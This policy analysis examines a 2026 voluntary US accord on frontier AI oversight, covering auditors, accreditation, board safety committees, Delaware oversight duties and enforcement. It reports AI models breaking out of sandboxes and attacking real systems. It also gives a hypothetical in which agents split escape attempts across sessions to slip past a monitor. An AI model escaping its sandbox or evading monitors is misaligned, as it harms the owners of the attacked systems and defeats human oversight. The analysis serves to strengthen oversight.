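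Random assignment would be harder to arrange. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. But only a handful of organizations have tested frontier models from the inside, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Choosing at random among so few could assign a specialist in biological risks to audit a sandbox. An administrator from outside the companies could instead choose a suitable auditor from a short list and keep it for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs.

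The six companies could pay for this through a common fund. That would solve only part of the problem, because AI evaluators depend on companies for access as well as money. METR, for example, has traditionally relied on donations instead of fees from developers, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer allows it. A company that dislikes a report could keep paying into the fund but answer questions slowly. The fund's rules would need to guarantee access for the whole term.

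Rechecks may be the easiest part to copy. With six companies, rechecking 20% of the audits would mean repeating only about one a year, so it would be better to repeat 20% of the tests within every audit. If an auditor had invented ten results, the second team would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of them. The Gujarat engineers could use the same equipment as the auditors at the same outlet. Evaluators would need saved versions of the model and its monitors, because the company might change both before the second team arrived. The two teams might also disagree about how to interpret a model's behavior, which leaves more room for judgment than a pollution reading does.

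The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to the accord, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant and the accord has no penalties. Directors would still learn of a fault from an honest audit, and the findings might embarrass the company if they became public. But a company willing to accept the embarrassment could leave the fault unfixed.

### Expertise

Independence is of little use if the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Neither a technical background nor one in assurance qualifies someone to examine everything. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to assess governance, controls and evidence.

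A company could test candidate auditors before hiring them by giving each one an old version of a monitor, with a flaw that engineers have since repaired, and seeing who finds it. A single test would favor candidates who are good at finding that type of flaw, so the company would need to test several types. The results would still show more about an auditor's skill than a list of certificates would.

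Auditors who run models must also be able to contain them, since Claude models have attacked real systems from environments that outsiders built or ran. Before any test, a company should ask the auditor to demonstrate its sandbox and how it would stop a run.

Four kinds of organization could plausibly take the role. The ratings in the table are approximate, and individual organizations differ.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Capacity |
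|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators | Strong on model behavior and on getting past monitors; less practiced at checking that a control ran every day | Some take no fees from developers, but all need developers' permission for deep access | Small; the best-known groups already have commitments |
| Accounting firms | Strong on sampling records and documenting faults; most need help with frontier models | Established professional rules, but clients pay and many firms also sell advice | Large staffs, with few frontier specialists |
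| Security assessors | Strong on networks, access rights and break-ins; weaker on alignment | Clients pay and can take their business elsewhere | Larger than the nonprofits, though few staff have tested frontier models |
| Government institutes | Experienced in testing frontier models; can draw on secret information about weapons | No need for clients' fees, but exposed to political pressure | Limited by public budgets and other duties |

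The accounting profession is confident that it suits the role. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarizes a joint report that calls the profession "ideally positioned" and notes that many firms already assess AI risks or check whether systems perform as required. This is useful preparation, but checking whether a system meets set requirements is easier than finding out whether a model would try to escape its sandbox.

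Government testers have knowledge that private ones can't obtain. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense. This knowledge matters most for biological and chemical threats, where a private evaluator may not know which information is dangerous.

The US government's own testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shows the weakness of this option. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House helped arrange the accord and would like it to succeed, so a center that answers to it might hesitate to publish that a signatory's controls don't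 work. The UK institute is further from that pressure but has no authority over American companies.

No candidate is strong on every criterion, so a joint team would probably serve a signatory best. An accounting firm or security assessor could check the records, a nonprofit could test the monitors by attacking them, and government specialists could advise on weapons. One organization should sign the overall opinion and take responsibility for it, because otherwise each member could assume that another had checked the sandbox.

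### Accreditation in 2026

On 19 October, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint assessment for AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk. One part is a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The other is certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which adds technical tests.

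The technical part is more demanding than ordinary certification. It involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter, according to Fieldguide (2026), a software company that obtained the certificate in May. Testers who return every quarter may notice that a change to an agent has weakened its safeguards, which could go undetected for months if they came only once a year.

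But the offering covers business risk from AI systems and agents, a narrower subject than the accord's. A business customer mainly needs to know whether an agent will leak data or make costly mistakes. A signatory could use the joint assessment for its commercial agents, but would need something more for its research models, which the accord also covers. The SOC 2 criteria are under revision, with public comments open until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

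The scheme has its own conflicts of interest. According to Schellman, people from Anthropic founded AIUC, which sells both certification and insurance for AI agents. Selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it could lose money when an agent it insures fails, but a strict standard would also leave it fewer certified agents to insure. Schellman was the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, so Desai's praise in Fortune for the joint offering is praise for a product that Desai's firm can sell.

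An older scheme uses ISO 42001, the international standard for how an organization manages AI. A company applies to a certifying firm, which checks the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing risk. A separate accreditation body checks that the certifying firm is competent and impartial. In the United States this is ANAB, which granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm accredited in May 2025. Another accounting firm, Aprio, announced its accreditation in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

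ISO 42001 partly addresses who checks the auditor, since the certifying firm can lose its accreditation. It does little to establish whether the firm could find a flaw in a frontier developer's monitor.

The signatories have to hire their auditors by 31 December, which leaves no time to build an accreditation scheme for frontier models first. Each company could publish its auditor's name, who chose the auditor, who pays it, what other business the two have together, and who will review the auditor's work. Readers could then judge the auditor's independence, and a later scheme could require the better arrangements.

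## The fourth layer: the independent committee of the board

Under the accord's fourth layer, reports from the engineers, the internal team and the external auditor go to an independent committee of the board of directors. If only the managers waiting to launch hear about faults, little may be done about them. Directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, so they have authority over everyone else in the company who decides on a release.

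In the wording quoted by Free Press Journal, the committee oversees everyone who runs or checks the controls, including the external auditors. It must also ensure that the company fixes any faults, which is harder because part-time directors can't fix a monitor themselves. They can only make the repair a condition of something managers want, such as a budget, a bonus or a release date, and the clause gives them no power over any of these. The clause also doesn't specify how many directors the committee needs, what they should know or how often they should meet after the first meeting, which the companies aim to hold by 31 January 2027.

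### What makes a director independent

The accord has no test of independence for directors or auditors. The obvious one to borrow for directors is the test for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee financial auditors at listed US companies.

Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if the company has employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any 12 months of that period for anything except serving on the board. Similar limits apply to the director's close relatives. The board must also conclude that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment. The SEC's rules are stricter for members of the audit committee, who can't accept any consulting or advisory fee from the company or be among the people who control it.

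This test would give some odd results in an AI company. It would exclude a professor who earned a small fee for advice on model safety, but could admit an investor who owns a large stake in the company. That makes some sense in accounting, because shareholders generally benefit from accurate accounts. But a large shareholder may gain a lot from an early release, while other people bear much of the harm if the model is dangerous. A signatory could address this by limiting how many shares committee members may own.

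Friendship and gratitude are harder to write into a rule, so courts consider them case by case. In a 2019 decision about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, Delaware's Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped get a college building named after him.

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia already need audit committees that pass the SEC's independence test. The rule covers only audit committees, so a separate AI safety committee at the same company would not have to pass the test. Anthropic joined these companies more recently, and expected its shares to begin trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). A newly listed company can start with one independent member on its audit committee, but a majority must be independent within 90 days and all of them within a year. Anthropic's 90 days end in mid-February,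 after the target date for the accord's first committee meetings.

### The signatories' boards

Many companies would give a new technical risk to the audit committee. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) found that 78% of companies reported that their audit committee oversees cybersecurity. An audit committee already has independent members who are used to questioning auditors. But boards choose those members mainly for their knowledge of accounting, and reviewing the accounts already takes up much of their time.

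The second column of the table is a judgment about which directors could most easily take on the role. It does not list committees that the companies have designated under the accord.

| Company | Likeliest home for the fourth layer | Members and powers | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Four members in late 2025, chaired by Zico Kolter; can require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business |
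| Anthropic | A committee of directors elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held such seats in October 2026; powers would come from the full board | The Trust elects most directors; the founders have 50.1% of the other votes |
| Alphabet | The risk and compliance committee it agreed to create in a 2025 settlement with shareholders | Oversees legal and regulatory risk; any say over releases has to come from the full board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes in 2025 |
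| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee | Independent directors; any say over releases has to come from the full board | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes in 2025 |
| Nvidia | Audit committee | Independent directors; any say over releases has to come from the full board | No single shareholder; Jensen Huang has under 5% |
| xAI | A committee of the SpaceX board | Would have to oversee AI alongside rockets and satellites | Elon Musk, who has long held most of SpaceX's votes |

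OpenAI has the clearest candidate for such a committee. It set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Four months later, Altman left and OpenAI made the committee independent, with Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California set out the committee's powers. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter can attend meetings of the board that runs the business but can't be a member of it.

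The committee belongs to the Foundation, while a separate company trains and sells the models. This probably doesn't matter under the accord, because the Foundation controls that company. A more serious concern is that the committee may not use its powers. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release. It is also unclear whether the committee heard the warnings that two employees gave OpenAI's executives before the attack on Hugging Face.

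Anthropic has a more unusual structure. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's main addition to the public benefit corporation form. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors through a special class of shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public.

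The trustees are not directors, so the Trust can't serve as the committee, but the directors it elects could. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the board had seven seats in early October and that the Trust could fill four of them. One of those four was vacant and the chief executive could break ties, so the Trust's three directors could lose a vote to the other three, who included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. Filling the vacancy would prevent this by giving the Trust's directors a majority.

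None of the three is known mainly for work on AI safety. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. As Anthropic noted when it announced his appointment, Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He therefore knows how a regulated industry decides that a product is safe enough to sell. The trustees' backgrounds also matter because the trustees choose the directors. They gained a scientist in October, when the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined them, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. A committee drawn from its directors would probably need a technical adviser who doesn't work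 for management.

### Founders with most of the votes

Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. A director there can still be independent under Nasdaq's rules, because they cover the director's jobs, payments and relationships with the company, not whose votes elected the director. But a shareholder with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason. Members of a committee that delayed a release against Zuckerberg's wishes would know they could lose their seats.

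Nasdaq also relaxes some of its rules for a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, although its audit committee must still be independent. Anthropic is a controlled company, according to its filing.

Meta has already had to solve a version of this problem. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion and agreed to create an independent privacy committee of its board. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, and removing one would take more than an ordinary majority. An outside assessor would report directly to the committee every quarter. Only the committee, not Zuckerberg, could remove the staff in charge of the privacy program.

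Meta could copy nearly all of this for AI safety, but the arrangement did not guarantee a sound privacy program. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully with the order and cited gaps that the assessor had found. Meta rejected the allegations. If the FTC was right, the outside assessor found the gaps and the company was too slow to act on them.

Anthropic's founders have more power than the Trust's control of the board suggests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of shares in the company's filing. The founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A committee of the Trust's directors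 would therefore be well protected from outside investors, but less protected from founders who had the staff's support.

That protection from investors may still be useful. Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the market asking shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). A delayed release would require even more patience from them.

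A founder can also dominate a board without holding many votes. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's directors were too ready to accept Huang's account of the company's dealings with a customer suspected of passing chips to China. Nvidia says a review found no evidence of this. Tian asks who carried out the review and whether they reported to independent directors or to management. A safety committee should be able to answer the same questions about any report it receives.

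### From a finding to a release decision

Suppose a signatory plans to release a model on 1 March. On 8 February, its external auditor finishes testing a monitor that should catch agents trying to leave a sandbox. The monitor catches all 300 ordinary attempts, but it misses 16 of the 40 attempts (40%) that an agent splits between two sessions.

The head of safety hired the auditor and receives the report first. Staff reasonably ask for time to check the facts. But if the auditor has no direct way to reach the directors, the checking can continue past 1 March and delay the finding, even though no one decided to hide it. The contract should let the auditor send the report to the committee and management at the same time, and meet the directors without executives in the room.

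Next, management prepares the committee's papers and reduces the report to one line, which states that the monitor caught 95% of staged attempts. That figure is accurate (324 of 340), but a director who read only that line would have no reason to ask about split attempts, and the finding would stall again. Management should be free to disagree with the auditor, but it should do so in a reply attached to the auditor's own text.

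Even a clear report can reach the committee too late. If the committee meets every three months and its next meeting is on 22 April, the model will have been in use for more than seven weeks before the directors discuss it. The company could require the committee to meet within five working days of a serious finding. The company also needs to settle what happens if the committee hasn't decided by the release date. Releasing by default would let the people who want to launch benefit from delay, whereas holding the release would give them a reason to get the evidence to the directors quickly.

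Suppose the committee meets on 15 February and wants to delay the release. If it can only advise, the chief executive may launch anyway. OpenAI's committee could stop the release. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and another executive made such decisions and informed the board and the Trust before going ahead. The directors would have known about the risk, but they would have had to step in to prevent the release.

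A reasonable argument against giving the committee a veto is that its members work part-time and might block a useful model because of a result they only half understand. Letting the committee delay the release for 30 days, after which the full board must decide, would reduce that danger and still give engineers time to fix the monitor.

The finding can stall again after the decision if the company promises a repair but sets no deadline, and the fault may still be there when the next model is ready. The committee should set a date and keep the matter open until the auditor has tested the repair. It should also ask how large the test was. If the repaired monitor caught all of 40 new split attempts, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 7% of such attempts.

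### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

The accord is voluntary, but directors have legal duties that depend on where their company is incorporated. Many large US companies, including Anthropic and Nvidia, are incorporated in Delaware. SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rules do not govern its directors.

Delaware's duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders who sue over a failure have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that the directors were careless. They sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to the people harmed.

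For years, courts dismissed most of these suits early. An exception was *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which followed a 2015 listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell's ice cream, in which three people died. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass on such results. The directors heard some favorable news about safety but little of the bad news. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court replied in 2019 that this did not amount to a system for the board itself to monitor food safety, and let the suit proceed.

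The Boeing case followed two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had many engineers and managers working on safety, but no board committee was responsible for it, and the directors had no regular way to hear employees' safety complaints. In 2021, a judge allowed claims against the directors to proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million. The Boeing and Blue Bell rulings established only that the shareholders' allegations, if true, would be enough to show that directors had broken their duty. Neither was a final judgment that they had.

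A weak committee may still satisfy the law. After Russian hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds, shareholders sued, alleging that the board had not received a report on cybersecurity from its committees in more than two years. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022. The reporting had been poor, but the board had assigned the subject to committees, and the shareholders had not shown bad faith.

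Tian reads Blue Bell and Boeing more broadly, concluding that boards must themselves monitor any risk that could sink the company, even an unforeseeable one. The SolarWinds decision suggests that courts are more forgiving. Tian also applies the duty to Nvidia's chip exports and its chief executive's conduct, not to the safety of AI models. Lawyers at the firm Akerman come closer to the accord's subject in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. They note that no final Delaware decision has yet applied the Caremark duty specifically to AI governance failures, but they believe the earlier cases provide a blueprint.

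Board minutes were important evidence in the Blue Bell case because the absence of any discussion of food safety supported the claim that the board had no system for monitoring it. Good minutes can help directors show that they did their job, but they can also prove that directors heard a warning and ignored it. An AI safety committee would do better to record each serious finding, what it decided and why than to write down as little as possible, as a cautious lawyer might advise. Without that record, neither the internal team nor the next auditor can check whether the company did what the directors ordered.

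## How compliance can be judged and what follows a breach

Nearly all the evidence that the four layers work stays inside the company. Directors can read the auditor's report and the internal team can read its own record of faults, but the accord gives nobody else a right to see either. Customers, journalists and legislators have to judge a signatory by what it chooses to publish and by incidents that become public by other means.

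### What an outsider could look for

A company could show in a few lines that it has a team, an auditor and a roadmap, but to show that these layers work, it would have to publish results, including some it would prefer to keep private.

| Layer | Would show that it exists | Would show that it works | Shows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | A dated list of controls and the models each one covers | The number of staged escape attempts and how many each monitor missed | A statement that safety is the company's first priority |
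| Internal team | The name of its head, its size and whom it reports to | Faults found, repairs overdue, and a test or launch that a fault delayed | The number of employees who "work on safety" |
| External auditor or evaluator | The auditor's own confirmation of the contract, its scope and who pays | A report in the auditor's words, with the access refused and a later test of the repairs | The company's summary of a favorable audit that nobody else can read |
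| Board committee | Its members, written powers and meeting dates | A decision that managers had to follow against their wishes | Biographies of distinguished directors |

Companies publish the material in the last column most readily, and all of it can be true. The roadmap due on 31 December could also end up in that column. Readers could later hold a company to the roadmap's dates, but a plan for a monitor doesn't stop a model from escaping.

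Counts of faults and incidents can mislead. A team that reports no faults after a year may have exceptional controls, but more likely it searched poorly. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching its old test records, and a rival that never searched would have had no incidents to report. It is more useful to ask who noticed an incident first and whether the same cause recurs. If the owner of the hacked system noticed before the developer did, the developer's monitoring probably failed.

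Outsiders also lack an agreed list of what the controls have to cover. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), reported after the December meeting that the "key areas" for monitoring still had no complete definition. An outsider can therefore criticize a gap in a company's monitoring but would struggle to call it a breach. By February, outsiders should be able to tell which companies have hired an auditor, if the companies disclose it. They may still be unable to judge the quality of some companies' controls.

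### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted that nobody announced a way to enforce it that day. The phrase means that the signatories gave their word in public and would deserve blame for breaking it, but it gives courts and agencies nothing to enforce. The accord doesn't name anyone who could rule on a complaint or set any consequence for a breach.

When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, President Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Trump also said that if frontier models are not used for good, "we are going to nab them", and he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies pursue criminals and foreign threats, and failing to hire an auditor is not a crime. Duball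 pointed out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency best placed to act on a broken public promise. Five days later, Trump chose the FTC's chairman to help lead the SI Force.

According to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026), Newsweek criticized the phrase "morally binding" in a commentary, arguing that AI can't conceive of morality and that people rarely associate the word with corporate boardrooms. The first objection doesn't apply, because the promises bind companies, not their models. The second is harder to dismiss, because a chief executive may be sincere at the signing and still break the promises when a rival is about to launch, and nothing in the accord penalizes that.

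A company with a bad reputation for safety could still lose users and recruits. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But people can only punish a breach they hear about, and few could say which developer has a working monitor.

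Investors have more at stake, although they also gain from an early launch. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it still faced commercial pressure.

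Large customers may be the most practical enforcers. A bank that buys access to a model could require in its contract that the supplier keep an independent auditor and hand over the auditor's opinion every year. Nobody can enforce the same promise in the accord, but the bank could sue for breach of contract.

The SI Force has no power under the accord to fine anyone, but it can summon the companies and embarrass them. Its first "action" came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A force that reacts to incidents involving the government may take less interest in a missed audit, though the December deadlines suggest steadier attention. The administration also has reasons to be lenient. It wants the industry to grow quickly, and The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI,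 and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

### The record of the 2023 commitments

Five of the six signatories have made similar promises to the White House before. In 2023, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia were among the companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated content. xAI did not take part.

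In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They gave points for public evidence that a company had done what the commitments described. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was only a little over half.

The companies did especially badly on the security of model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%, and the low overall figure comes mainly from the zeros. The study measured disclosed behavior, so a zero means a company had published nothing the researchers could credit. Some of these companies may protect their weights well without saying so, since a detailed description of the defenses could help a thief.

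A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company might have tested its models anyway. The same doubt applies to the accord. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had previously promised to. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. The accord has no clause on such disclosure, so scoring it by the same method would mostly measure how much each company chooses to publish.

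Two other cases suggest what follows a broken promise. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The company dissolved the team the following May, and Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised one within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August. Both companies got some bad press, and both were still leading developers when they signed the accord.

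### When a broken promise could count as deception

American law punishes some false statements even when they were voluntary. Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a company deceives consumers if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) traces how the FTC built much of its privacy work on this rule. Many companies had no federal duty to publish a privacy policy, but if they published one and then broke it, the FTC treated that as deceiving their users.

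The FTC has also applied the rule to voluntary schemes. It brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be current members of Safe Harbor, an arrangement for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. By analogy, a signatory would take a serious risk if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor checks its controls.

The accord's own wording is a weaker basis for a case. Much of it describes what companies believe and should do, as the Council on Foreign Relations observed. A company's lawyers would also argue that a promise about the future doesn't become false just because the company later fails to keep it. That argument is harder to make about a claim of present practice on a product page or in a safety report.

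States have similar laws, and California's are broad. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that Nike's public replies to critics of its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech and so be subject to the rules on false advertising. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. A developer's public statements about its safety audits look fairly similar to Nike's replies. Private plaintiffs in California now also have to show that they lost money because of the false statement, which would be difficult for a typical chatbot user. The state's attorney general does not have to show such a loss.

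Under securities law, investors can sue over a false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important. They generally have to prove that the company made it knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. Courts often dismiss suits over vague praise, which they call puffery. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds, a software company that had been hacked, including claims over press releases and blog posts. The judge allowed a claim over a security statement on the company's website, which described specific practices for passwords and access. The commission dropped the case in 2025, before any court gave a final ruling on the statement.

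On that reasoning, a signatory could probably write "we have robust controls" without much risk, but it would take a serious risk by falsely claiming that "our monitor checks every training run." The rule is stricter for companies that have just sold shares to the public, as Anthropic planned to do in November. Buyers can sue such a company over an important misstatement in its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to mislead them.

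The statements in the table that would be most informative to outsiders are also the ones that expose a company to a lawsuit if they are wrong. A cautious lawyer may therefore recommend publishing the last column instead.

A company can also be sued over the harm itself, regardless of what it promised. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack accuse OpenAI of violating California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act and argue that the models' autonomy is no defense. A plaintiff in a case like this might cite the accord as evidence of which precautions the leading developers consider responsible, and then ask why the defendant had not taken them.

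### Laws that already cover the same ground

Some signatories already have legal duties that overlap with the four layers. The table shows the status of each set of rules in early December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Overlap with the four layers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, including internal governance; the company must disclose its use of outside assessors but need not hire any | $1 million per violation |
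| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A similar framework, with faster reporting of incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | The code has a counterpart to every layer | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government access to models before release | None |

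SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord was signed. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The accord lacks such a definition. Under SB 53, a company must publish its framework and comply with it, give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and tell its directors about those reports at least once a quarter. Warnings like those of the two OpenAI employees could reach the board this way.

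SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. This ban may be the closest thing the accord has to an enforcement clause. If a signatory falsely announced that an auditor had approved its safeguards against biological weapons, California's attorney general could seek a penalty without showing that any customer relied on the claim. But the Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and many of the failures the accord covers, such as a model breaking into one company's database, are much smaller.

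New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect the day after the accord's first deadlines. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's SB 53, but companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. Unlike Illinois, neither state requires companies to hire an outside auditor.

The European rules come closest to the accord. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a board-level body should be responsible for oversight, executives and their teams for managing risks, and internal or external reviewers for checking the process. Independent evaluators should also test the models that pose the greatest risks, with some exceptions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A year later, Meta's chief executive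 drafted an accord with much the same structure and no penalties.

Companies that don't sign the code still have to comply with the Act in some other way. Those that do sign must send their frameworks and reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. European officials may therefore have evidence about American companies' controls that the American public can't see.

Under the federal executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day review. The agencies can't approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration's wider framework for frontier models was still secret in October, when Democrats pressed the White House about it, according to Gold's *Democrats press White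 House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). While the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has complied with it.

### The dispute over self-regulation

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as a success in itself, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, Basu reports. There is a reasonable argument for this view. Developers know their own systems best, and Anthropic and OpenAI rebuilt their monitoring within months of the summer's break-ins, while Congress was still arguing over drafts. A law that fixed the technical details in 2025 might have required a sandbox and no further safeguards. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including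 in safety.

Zuckerberg and Amodei defended the accord more modestly, as a start, but they probably had different next steps in mind. Zuckerberg told reporters it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do", which leaves any further steps to the companies. Amodei made clear in November that he wanted legislation.

Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when it costs them money. On the day of the signing, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of the share price. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's offering is slight evidence against this doubt, but a company can reverse a voluntary delay at any time. Two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies had asked senators for mandatory, independent audits and government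 safety standards. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed, warned that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The accord includes independent audits, but they are voluntary and the companies set the safety standards.

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to go further and pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards, Roll Call reports. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat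 to national security.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. His concern about authority has some support, since the White House has already asked the department's testing center for informal reports. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

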